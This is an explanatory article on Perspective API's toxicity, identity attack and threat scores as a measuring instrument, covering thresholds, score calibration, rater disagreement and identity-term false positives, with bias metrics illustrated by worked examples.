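# Perspective API's toxicity sub-scores as a measuring instrument: identity words, dialect and independent audits

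## What Perspective is and what its scores report

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the text-scoring service Perspective in February 2017. A website or a researcher sent it a comment, and it returned scores between 0 and 1. The best known, the toxicity score, rated how likely a reader was to find the comment toxic. Requests went through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that one program uses to make requests to another. Access was free, and by 2021 traffic had grown to 500 million requests a day (VentureBeat, *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*).

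Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, traced the project to a meeting between a Jigsaw team and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign around video games. The team concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations and that human moderators could not keep up with the volume of comments, and both ideas shaped the product. According to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017), Jigsaw was testing Perspective with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, and already defined a toxic comment by whether it would make someone leave a conversation. Perspective had only one score at first (Fortune, 2017).

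Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective's last day of service would be 31 December 2026 and that it would not offer direct migration support. It accepted requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026. Jigsaw said it was ending the service because AI had advanced and fewer people now wanted a standalone tool for this job.

### From a sentence to a decision

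To score a comment, a news site's software sends Perspective the text and names the attributes it wants, such as toxicity or threat. Perspective returns one number per attribute. Jigsaw's documentation gives the example "You are an idiot", which it suggests might get 0.8 for toxicity. The model scores only the text and has no access to who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports as missing from the published documentation.

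The user of the service chooses the score above which a comment is rejected or counted as toxic. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections, by default rejects comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, so "You are an idiot" would just get through. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of sentence openings for testing language models, would count that comment as toxic because its threshold is 0.5. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) uses a much stricter threshold, a severe toxicity score above 0.9, to reduce false alarms, even though it will miss many toxic comments.

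The choice of threshold can change a study's findings. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, looked at tweets sent to Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the United Kingdom's 2017 election. Two tweets counted as toxic at a threshold of 0.8, and ten at 0.7.

On the project's early web page, Conversation AI, Jigsaw advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested using the scores to help moderators choose what to review, readers choose what to read, or writers reconsider what they were about to post.

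Besides toxicity, Jigsaw offered several narrower sub-scores, each defined in about one sentence. The table's definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. The other definitions come from Jigsaw's descriptions as reproduced in the manual for *peRspective*, a package for the R programming language. Entries without quotation marks are paraphrases.

| Attribute | Definition |
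|---|---|
| Toxicity | "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion" |
| Severe toxicity | What crowdworkers considered "very toxic"; much less sensitive to, for example, friendly swearing |
| Identity attack | "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity" |
| Insult | Remarks that offend, provoke or speak badly of one person or several |
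| Profanity | Swearing and other obscene language |
| Threat | "an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence against an individual or group" |

Perspective also had scores for sexually explicit text and flirtation. Jigsaw built a separate set of scores, with labels such as "spam" and "attack on author", from 16 million comments moderated at The New York Times.

The older documentation that *peRspective* preserves lists only toxicity and severe toxicity as ready for production. Identity attack and threat appear under "experimental", with a warning that Jigsaw had trained them on less data and tested them less thoroughly. Both had reached production status by the time Rieder and Skop examined the service in 2021. Early studies that rely on either sub-score therefore used a measure that Jigsaw vouched for less than it did for toxicity.

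### Counting the errors

A classifier that flags comments scoring above a threshold can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless comment or miss a harmful one. As an invented example, suppose people read 1,000 comments and agree that 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, and the classifier then flags every comment that scores above its threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
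| Harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful comments that it misses: 30 out of 100, or 30%. As the threshold rises, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same. Even when the false positive rate is low, many flags can be wrong. In this example, 45 of the 115 flagged comments are harmless, nearly two in five, because harmless comments far outnumber harmful ones.

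AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless comment, so an AUC of 0.97 would mean that the harmful comment scored higher in 87,300 of them.

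*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites the AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw documented on its test sets as grounds for relying on Perspective's scores. These are good figures, but a high overall AUC can hide errors concentrated in one group of comments. In a test set of 900 harmless and 100 harmful comments, for example, 20 of the harmless ones might mention a particular minority. If all 20 scored higher than every harmful comment, 2,000 of the 90,000 pairs would be ranked wrongly. That would lower the AUC by only about 0.02, so the classifier could still reach 0.97.

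### How Jigsaw trained the models

The models learned from people's judgements. Rieder and Skop found that, for the main family of scores, Jigsaw paid crowdworkers, who do small online tasks, to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Some of the comments came from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors argue about articles. At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the surrounding conversation. They also marked yes or no for five narrower properties: profanity, sexual content, identity-based attack, insult and threat. Their instructions differed slightly from the definition Jigsaw gave the public.

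The ten ratings then had to be combined into one training target. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of rater identity listed among the team's own papers on Jigsaw's research page, uses the fraction of raters who marked the comment toxic. In an example from *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), six of ten raters call a comment toxic, so its label is 0.6. The model is trained to predict that fraction for text that nobody has rated.

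Outsiders can inspect part of the training data. Jigsaw released about 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments and roughly two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. It also trained the service on comments it did not release, because some contributors did not want theirs passed on.

Perspective's early production models turned each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then fed the sequence to a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small pattern detectors along the text. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* reports that the service later used a single-language CNN distilled from a multilingual version of the language model BERT, meaning that Jigsaw had trained the CNN to reproduce BERT's outputs. Odd spelling could defeat the service in those years. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*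 (2021) describes a test in which an expletive inserted into the middle of "nobody" scored 0.21, compared with 0.93 when the expletive had spaces around it.

Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, dealt with this by building a model that reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of words. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes for usefulness and uses those scores to blend the blocks into something like a word fragment. The fragments go into a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Because the model has no fixed vocabulary, it can process misspellings and emoji that such a vocabulary might omit, and one model can serve many languages.

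Jigsaw first trained this model to fill in missing stretches of text from web pages and from a private store of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then trained the model on 38 million labelled records in 18 languages, with English the most common. On test data from the service's own traffic, the larger version of the model, which Jigsaw deployed, reached an AUC of 0.977 in English, compared with 0.974 for the existing service. AUC varied more between languages than between the old and new models. The same new model reached 0.947 in Dutch and 0.819 in Indonesian.

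Jigsaw began using the new model on 9 December 2021, but only for ten newly added languages. English and the other existing languages stayed on their older models, which Lees and colleagues wrote that they planned to replace over time. Readers therefore cannot tell from the publication date alone which architecture produced the scores in an English-language study. Scores also changed when Jigsaw updated its models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports a 49% fall in the number of "toxic" texts in one unchanged dataset.

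### What a score of 0.8 means

A toxicity score can't generally be read as the share of people who would find a comment toxic, although Jigsaw has described it that way. According to its documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of how removing toxic posts affects online debate, likewise interprets 0.8 as meaning that around 80% of users would judge the content toxic. The reading is natural because the model was trained to predict a fraction of raters. Much of the mismatch comes from a step between the model and the user.

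That step is normalisation, in which Jigsaw adjusted its toxicity scores with isotonic regression. This method fits a step function that never decreases, mapping a model's outputs to the share of texts that are toxic. It changes the scores but keeps the texts in the same order, apart from ties. Jigsaw never published the full method, but Vidgen and colleagues understood its main purpose to be keeping 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderators when a new model replaced the old one. According to the technical documentation that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

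Hardly any real collection of comments looks like that, and the difference matters a great deal. At best, a score of 0.8 means that in a half-toxic collection four out of five texts with this score are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. Now suppose that only one comment in twenty is toxic, so that the odds before anyone looks at a score are 1 to 19. If toxic and harmless comments otherwise score as they did in Jigsaw's dataset, the odds at 0.8 become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. For a score *s* and a true share of toxic texts *p*, the probability is

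*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

It equals *s* only when *p* is one half (or when *s* is exactly 0 or 1).

Vidgen and colleagues measured the gap between scores and probabilities on real text. They drew 1,000 of the election tweets, spread evenly over the range of scores, and had five trained annotators label each one using Jigsaw's definition. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of toxicity of only about 0.2. The classifier put the tweets in roughly the right order, with an AUC of 0.899, but its scores were wrong as probabilities. The balanced dataset probably explains only part of the gap. The annotators also differed widely, with the most lenient labelling 12 tweets toxic and the strictest 103, and any conversion from scores to probabilities depends on whose judgement it aims to match.

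Ratings from a broader group also fail to support the claim that eight in ten readers would find a typical comment scored 0.8 toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* counts a comment as toxic if its median rating is "moderately toxic" or higher. Toxic comments were more common at higher scores, but they did not outnumber benign ones at any score level. If the claim were true, the median reader would find a typical 0.8 comment toxic, and most comments in the upper range should be toxic. The shortfall may be partly because "moderately toxic" is a higher bar than a plain yes.

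The scores express how likely a reader is to see the attribute in the text, and Rieder and Skop state that the scores do not reflect severity. A mild insult that everyone recognises could outscore a veiled death threat that half its readers miss. Likewise, a high threat score does not estimate how dangerous a comment is. A comment scored 0.8 is not twice as toxic as one scored 0.4, or twice as likely to be toxic. A user can reasonably use two scores only to rank the comments, and that ranking is right most of the time but not always.

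### How researchers used it

Perspective was built for comment sections, but much of its influence came through research. Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it as a baseline, comparing its results with human labels or other classifiers. Another 61 used it to evaluate large language models, for instance by scoring their output. Another 50 were in computational social science, mostly large studies of online discussion, and 29 used its scores to filter toxic text out of training data. The remaining 18 critiqued the tool.

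Perspective was the measuring instrument in 140 papers, so its errors carried over into their results. The true number is higher, because the search could not retrieve 57 papers, and following citations turned up 12 that the search terms had missed.

Perspective became popular in good part because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Once *RealToxicityPrompts* and HELM, a widely used suite of tests for language models, had built it in, anyone who wanted comparable numbers had a reason to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues describe the usual practice as keeping only the toxicity score and applying a threshold to it. The service also returned scores for identity attack and threat, which Jigsaw had once labelled experimental, but these got much less attention.

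## Deciding what an identity attack or threat score can stand for

Anyone using either sub-score first has to decide what it will stand for. The amount of hate speech on a forum is different from the number of comments that readers would see as attacks on someone's identity, and Jigsaw trained the identity attack score on something close to the second. Social scientists call what a score is supposed to measure its construct, and they expect an explicit definition of it and evidence that the score captures it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Jigsaw left the construct too vague to validate. Jigsaw's short definitions do not explain how the attributes differ, how they relate to toxicity or whether the set is complete.

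### Mention, criticism, attack and threat

A comment can mention a social group, criticise it, attack it or threaten it. The examples below are invented, and the last two columns give the scores expected under Jigsaw's definitions.

| Comment | What it does | Identity attack | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two of my colleagues are Catholic." | Mentions a group | Low | Low |
| "The Catholic Church is wrong to bar women from the priesthood." | Criticises a group's institution | Low | Low |
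| "Catholics are too stupid to vote." | Attacks a group | High | Low |
| "If Catholics move into this street, I'll burn their houses down." | Threatens a group | High | High |
| "I'll break your legs." | Threatens a person, whatever their identity | Low | High |

Most comments that mention a group do not attack it, even when the group gets a lot of abuse. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists the share of toxic comments for several groups in the Civil Comments data that Jigsaw released. Comments mentioning homosexual people had the highest share among the groups listed, at 28% compared with 8% for all comments, but the other 72% were not toxic.

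Jigsaw's definition of an identity attack helps least with criticism, because it sets a low threshold by including "negative" comments as well as hateful ones. The comment about the priesthood is aimed at an institution's rule, so a low score seems right. But two careful readers could label "Catholics vote the way their priests tell them to" differently. It is a negative comment about people and their religion, but much milder than calling them stupid. A study that has to separate criticism from attack needs to write its own rule and check the scores against it.

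The threat definition has gaps too. It refers to an intention to do harm, so it is unclear whether a wish ("I hope their church burns down") or a victim's report ("He said he would burn my house down") counts. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) scored 10,845 comments from r/Stalking, a Reddit forum where many victims of stalking ask for help. It counted any score above 0.5 as positive for six attributes, including identity attack and threat. People who support a stalking victim will naturally repeat and discuss threats, and the paper warns that Perspective may misclassify language about abuse. It treats the scores as signals of potentially harmful language, not as judgements about what a commenter intended.

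Some threats are recognisable only from the conversation around them. "See you at your place tonight" might be an invitation or a threat. Jigsaw's *Research*, a list of the team's papers and datasets, summarises a study in which seeing the context could flip raters' toxicity judgements. Perspective scored each text alone, so its threat score can stand only for threats that a reader would recognise from the text's own words.

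### What the raters were labelling

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the labelling instructions accepted either one. "Shut up, you muppet" between old friends is rude but drives nobody away. A courteous but graphic description of an injury might drive readers away without being rude. Both could be labelled toxic under the instructions, though neither meets the public definition. A paper that quotes the public definition therefore describes something narrower than what the model learned.

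The condition about leaving is also doubtful as a claim about how people behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), who found that removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also cite evidence that toxic conversations on Twitter drew more replies than others. A toxicity score is therefore a poor measure of how many people a comment drives away, although the target of an insult may leave while onlookers stay to watch. The definitions of identity attack and threat make no claim about leaving, so they avoid this problem.

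Outsiders know about the identity attack and threat labels mostly from the public data. Jigsaw's raters labelled 450,000 of the Civil Comments for the identities they mentioned, as well as for toxicity and its subtypes, such as threat. Because identity mentions and identity attacks have separate labels, a researcher can select comments labelled as mentioning an identity but not as attacking it. But Borkan and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, did not analyse the subtype labels, so their paper contains no evidence on whether raters agreed about what an identity attack was.

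Each subtype label, like the toxicity label, is the fraction of raters who applied it, according to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project. Sources differ somewhat on the number of raters. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, report ten per comment, and more than a hundred for some. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) gives an average of three to ten and sometimes up to a thousand. A threat label of 0.4 could therefore reflect two people out of five or forty out of a hundred.

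### How rare the labels are

Duchêne and colleagues counted a comment as positive for a label when more than half of its raters had assigned that label. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for 1,999,516 comments.

| Label | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 159,782 | 8.0% |
| Insult | 118,079 | 5.9% |
| Identity attack | 14,761 | 0.74% |
| Threat | 4,725 | 0.24% |
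| Severe toxicity | 13 | less than 0.001% |

About one comment in 135 is an identity attack and one in 423 is a threat. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* counts 21,384 toxic comments, 2,117 labelled "identity hate" and 689 labelled threats in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data. Both collections have about three threats and nine or ten identity attacks for every hundred toxic comments. The majority rule makes threats and identity attacks look rarer than some readers would judge them to be, because a comment that four raters in ten saw as a threat is not counted as one.

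How far a user can trust a flag depends partly on how rare harmful comments are. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful comments that the classifier flags. *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, reports a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.0034, or about one harmless comment in 300. Its precision was still only 0.63, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. Its recall was also 0.63. Together, these three figures imply that about 0.9% of the comments were attacks.

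If a classifier made errors at exactly these rates on Civil Comments, its precision would be about 58% for identity attacks, which make up 0.74% of comments, and about 30% for threats, which make up 0.24%. About seven in ten threat flags would therefore be false alarms. Precision would be lower for threats only because they are rarer.

A single figure, F1, often summarises precision and recall. It is their harmonic mean:

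F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and low whenever precision or recall is low. In the earlier invented example, the classifier flagged 115 comments, including 70 of the 100 harmful ones, so its precision is 0.61, its recall is 0.70 and its F1 is 0.65.

Duchêne and colleagues trained 16 models on Civil Comments, none of them Perspective, to predict six of the labels. Average AUC was high, from 0.95 to 0.98, but average F1 over the six labels was only 0.33 to 0.47. Recall was mostly high and precision was low, between 0.30 and 0.48. Every model's F1 rose, to between 0.46 and 0.60, when they pooled all the decisions so that the common labels counted for most, which suggests that the rare labels lowered the average. Some of the low precision comes from the training, because the team discarded 90% of the comments that had none of the labels and,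 in most runs, gave extra weight to the positive examples. Both steps encourage a model to flag too much. Still, a high AUC for identity attack or threat doesn't show that most of the flagged comments deserve the label.

Checking the scores also takes a lot of work because identity attacks and threats are rare. A random sample of 1,000 Civil Comments would contain about seven identity attacks and two threats, too few to estimate recall. A researcher has to label far more comments, or sample more of the high-scoring ones and correct for the oversampling.

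### Identity attack as a stand-in for hate speech

Researchers often want to measure hate speech, which Perspective never offered as an attribute. Hartmann and colleagues describe hate speech as targeting people for protected characteristics, such as race or religion, while toxicity covers rude language in general, so identity attack is the closer match. Researchers who use identity attack to measure hate speech usually admit that the two differ, but others have used the toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech or incivility without mentioning the mismatch. For much of the past decade, a researcher who rejected Perspective might also have ended up with something worse. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested hate speech detection in realistic conditions, Perspective did very poorly but still beat the academic models.

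Identity attack scores still match hate speech only loosely. Jigsaw's definition has no list of protected characteristics, so an attack on someone as a vegan or a Texan could qualify. The word "negative" also lets in remarks that few definitions of hate speech would cover. Hate speech can also avoid naming its target. "We all know who owns the banks" contains no identity term and no insult, but many readers will recognise an old slander against Jews. Hartmann and colleagues write that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that depends on such background knowledge, and cite Mihaljević and Steffen (2022), who found that it detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. Perspective also tends to label counterspeech, meaning replies that condemn hate, as hateful. A count of identity attacks can therefore include these replies while missing some hate speech.

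Gervais and colleagues (2025), as reported by Hartmann and colleagues, provide the clearest figure on a mismatch. They compared Perspective scores for tweets by members of Congress with human coding of political incivility, and the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Precision and recall therefore cannot both be above one third, so even at the best threshold either most of the flagged tweets were civil or Perspective missed most of the uncivil ones. A politician can accuse an opponent of treason in polite words, which gives a score trained on rudeness little to detect. F1 also falls when the thing being sought is rare, so the figure combines the mismatch of constructs with the effect of rarity. The comparison doesn't directly test identity attack against hate speech, but it gives reason to doubt that two neighbouring concepts will produce similar measurements.

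*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Jigsaw's study of rater identity, reports that the toxicity score reached an AUC of 0.974 on Jigsaw's own Civil Comments data and 0.664 on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech. The Civil Comments labels come from the same scheme that produced Perspective's training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that agreement with such a benchmark shows only that the model learned the scheme.

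*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* offers more evidence against using the toxicity score for hate speech. It surveyed 17,280 people in the United States, who rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The stronger evidence is in 100 comments that Perspective scored far higher than participants did. Of these, 82 contained profanity that participants did not mind, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!" The score was following swear words, which can appear in harmless comments and be absent from hateful ones. Among 100 comments that participants found much more toxic than Perspective did, 39% were attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people, and another 9% were threats of violence or rape. That alone doesn't prove that Perspective is especially likely to miss identity attacks, because participants saw them in about half of the toxic comments in the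 whole dataset.

An identity attack score can reasonably be used to find comments that a person should read. To estimate how much hate speech a forum contains, a researcher would need a sample from that forum, labelled using a written definition of hate speech, and would need to report the score's precision and recall on that sample. A low score is very weak evidence that antisemitism, or any other hostility often expressed through allusion, is absent.

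### Whose judgement the scores reproduce

Perspective was trained to predict raters' judgments, so it matters who the raters were and whether they agreed. They may agree very little on the narrower categories. In the 17,280-person survey, five people rated each of 107,620 comments, and anyone who found a comment at least slightly toxic also chose from categories including threat and identity attack. The median kappa for agreement on these categories was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The best group of five reached 0.57. When all five called a comment toxic, they chose identical categories only 0.4% of the time.

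One comment in the survey told "Deep State participants" to "go jump off the Brooklyn Bridge", and it was labelled both a threat and an identity attack. It arguably meets neither of Jigsaw's definitions, because the writer does not state an intention to hurt anyone and a supposed conspiracy is hardly an identity group. The kappa probably understates agreement on ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately oversampled comments that people tend to disagree about. Participants could also tick several categories, which made exact matches harder. Even so, agreement this low is a reason to doubt that "threat" and "identity attack" mean the same thing to everyone.

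The disagreements partly follow participants' identities and their experiences with toxic content. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and the odds of labelling a toxic comment a threat were 1.87 times as high. People who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, and those who had seen others targeted had 0.78 times the odds.

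Jigsaw tested the effect of raters' identity more directly in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* Goyal and colleagues took 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, a third sampled for mentions of African Americans, a third for mentions of LGBTQ people and a third for neither. Three pools of US raters each gave every comment five ratings. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool consisted of people who were neither. The table gives the African American and LGBTQ pools' odds of applying a label relative to the control pool's, calculated from the ratios in the paper.

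| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.01 (not statistically significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

The largest gaps are for threat. On toxicity alone, African American raters and the control pool appear to have seen the comments in much the same way. Most of the differences are small, but with 382,500 ratings even a small difference is statistically significant. The pools' average ratings were at least one point apart on about 6% of comments for identity attack and on 0.5% or fewer for threat, where nearly every comment is clearly not a threat. Individual disagreements also went in both directions.

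On some comments, the LGBTQ and control raters disagreed almost completely. Four of the five control raters rated "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters found a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour toxic, but no control rater did. The paper prints 12 comments on which a specialised pool and the control pool disagreed. Perspective's toxicity score was closer to the control pool on eight of them, closer to the specialised pool on three, and midway on one. The authors picked those comments for the size of the disagreement, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

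Ordinary rating panels tend to reproduce the majority's view. If Jigsaw's raters had mirrored the United States population figures that Goyal and colleagues cite, a panel of ten would have included about one African American rater and, more often than not, no LGBTQ rater. Goyal and colleagues recommend having comments that mention a group rated by members of that group, to find out whether opinions differ. They leave open whose label to use if opinions do differ.

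Raters' attitudes may matter more than their group membership. In the first of two US studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, then answered questions about their beliefs. The higher people scored on a standard scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they tended to find the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57 (0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how racist they found those posts, although Black participants found them slightly more offensive.

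In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, six people to a post, and Sap and colleagues compared the ratings with Perspective's toxicity scores. On the 113 anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Sap and colleagues suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as people who score high on racist beliefs do.

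The evidence for this claim is thin. The difference between the correlations narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the authors call the analysis a pilot. Both correlations are weak, so the scores did not track either group's ratings closely. The difference could also have arisen if people with few racist beliefs rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as very racist, because so little variation in their ratings would weaken the correlation. The study also used the toxicity score, although identity attack would have been the natural score to compare with ratings of racism.

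The finding about the raters is much firmer, and it is enough to skew the model's scores. If more of the raters hold racist beliefs, the pool will give racist posts lower labels, and a model trained on those labels will learn to score such posts lower. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw did not document its annotators' demographics, so outsiders cannot work out how far this happened.

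## Testing for false positives caused by identity words

Jigsaw's early toxicity models gave high scores to harmless sentences that named certain groups. In examples from Conversation AI's slides, a model trained without any correction scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" at 0.46. A news site that rejected comments scoring above 0.8 would have rejected the film festival announcement.

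An identity-term false positive is a harmless text that scores high because it contains a word for a social group. These errors can mislead researchers as well as moderators. If people on an LGBTQ forum and a gardening forum are equally polite, a scorer with this fault will still make the LGBTQ forum look more toxic.

### How a group's name becomes evidence of toxicity

People often use "gay" as an insult online, so many comments that contain the word are toxic, and raters correctly label them as toxic. Training adjusts the model to match these labels, and raising the score whenever "gay" appears improves the match. The model could have learned to use the surrounding words to tell an insult from a description, but the data contained too few harmless uses of "gay" for this shortcut to cause many errors. In "I am a gay man", the other words are weak evidence either way, so "gay" largely determines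 the score.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the imbalance in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic, so about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%). The last column of the table applies the same calculation to other terms, and its figures are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

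| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had seen good results on its test data and checked that the raters' labels were accurate before users found the problem. Neither check could reveal the fault, because the labels were right and the shortcut would also work on test comments from the same source, which would have the same imbalance. After users complained, a second check found that most training comments with terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. The Wikipedia figures support that for "gay" but not for "black" or "Muslim",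 although Perspective's full training data also included comments from elsewhere.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the fault by adding harmless text containing the most affected terms to the training set, enough to bring each term's toxic share down to the dataset average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 examples they checked were. The 4,620 additions enlarged the training set by less than 4%. To test whether extra text alone would help, they trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles instead.

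To test the models, the team wrote templates, sentences with a gap for an identity term. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. Filling the gaps from a list of about 50 terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term goes into the same sentences, so any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves.

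The team set each model's threshold where its false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. It then compared the false positive rate for each term *t* with the rate for all the template sentences and added up the differences:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|.

The sum is 0 if every term has the same false positive rate. The false negative version works the same way.

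| | Original model | Balanced model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

Balancing the training data cut the total gap between the identity terms' false positive rates and the overall rate by 29%, and left AUC on ordinary comments almost unchanged. Adding random text did not help. The reported totals are larger than about 50 terms could produce in one model, so they probably add up all ten training runs of each model. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, which is still large.

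The test also favours the fix, because the team chose the terms to balance from the same list it used to fill the templates. The test therefore shows little about groups missing from that list. The models were research models trained only on Wikipedia comments, so none of these numbers measures the live service.

### Measuring the fault without a threshold

Equality differences depend on the threshold, and many users never set one because they rank comments or average their scores. Dixon and colleagues therefore also proposed pinned AUC. To calculate it for "gay", a tester mixes a sample of texts containing "gay" with an equal-sized sample from the whole dataset and computes the AUC of the mixture. If harmless texts containing "gay" score higher than harmful texts in general, pinned AUC falls because many pairs are in the wrong order. In the template test, the sum of the differences between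 the terms' pinned AUCs and the overall AUC fell from 6.37 to 4.07 after balancing.

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a follow-up report by the same team, warned that pinned AUC can hide bias unless testers carefully control the mix of toxic and harmless texts. In real comments, some groups appear in toxic texts far more often than others. Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with three measures that avoid this problem, and called the texts that mention a group the subgroup and all other texts the background.

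| Measure | Harmful texts come from | Harmless texts come from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The model cannot tell harmful from harmless texts about the group |
| Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC | Background | Subgroup | Harmless texts about the group score too high, causing false positives |
| Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC | Subgroup | Background | Harmful texts about the group score too low, causing false negatives |

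An invented test set of 1,000 comments shows how they work.

| Comments | Number | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, group not mentioned | 90 | All 0.80 |
| Harmless, group not mentioned | 860 | All 0.10 |
| Harmful, group mentioned | 10 | All 0.95 |
| Harmless, group mentioned | 40 | 30 at 0.85 and 10 at 0.30 |

As in the earlier AUC example, there are 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless comment. Only 2,700 of them, or 3%, are in the wrong order, namely those that match the 90 harmful background comments with the 30 harmless comments that scored 0.85. Overall AUC is therefore an excellent 0.97. Subgroup AUC is 1, because every harmful comment about the group scores above every harmless one. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC uses only the 90 × 40 = 3,600 pairs of a harmful background comment and a harmless comment about the group. Since 2,700 of those are in the wrong order, BPSN AUC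 is 0.25, far worse than random scoring. At a threshold of 0.7, the model would flag three quarters of the harmless comments about the group and no other harmless comments.

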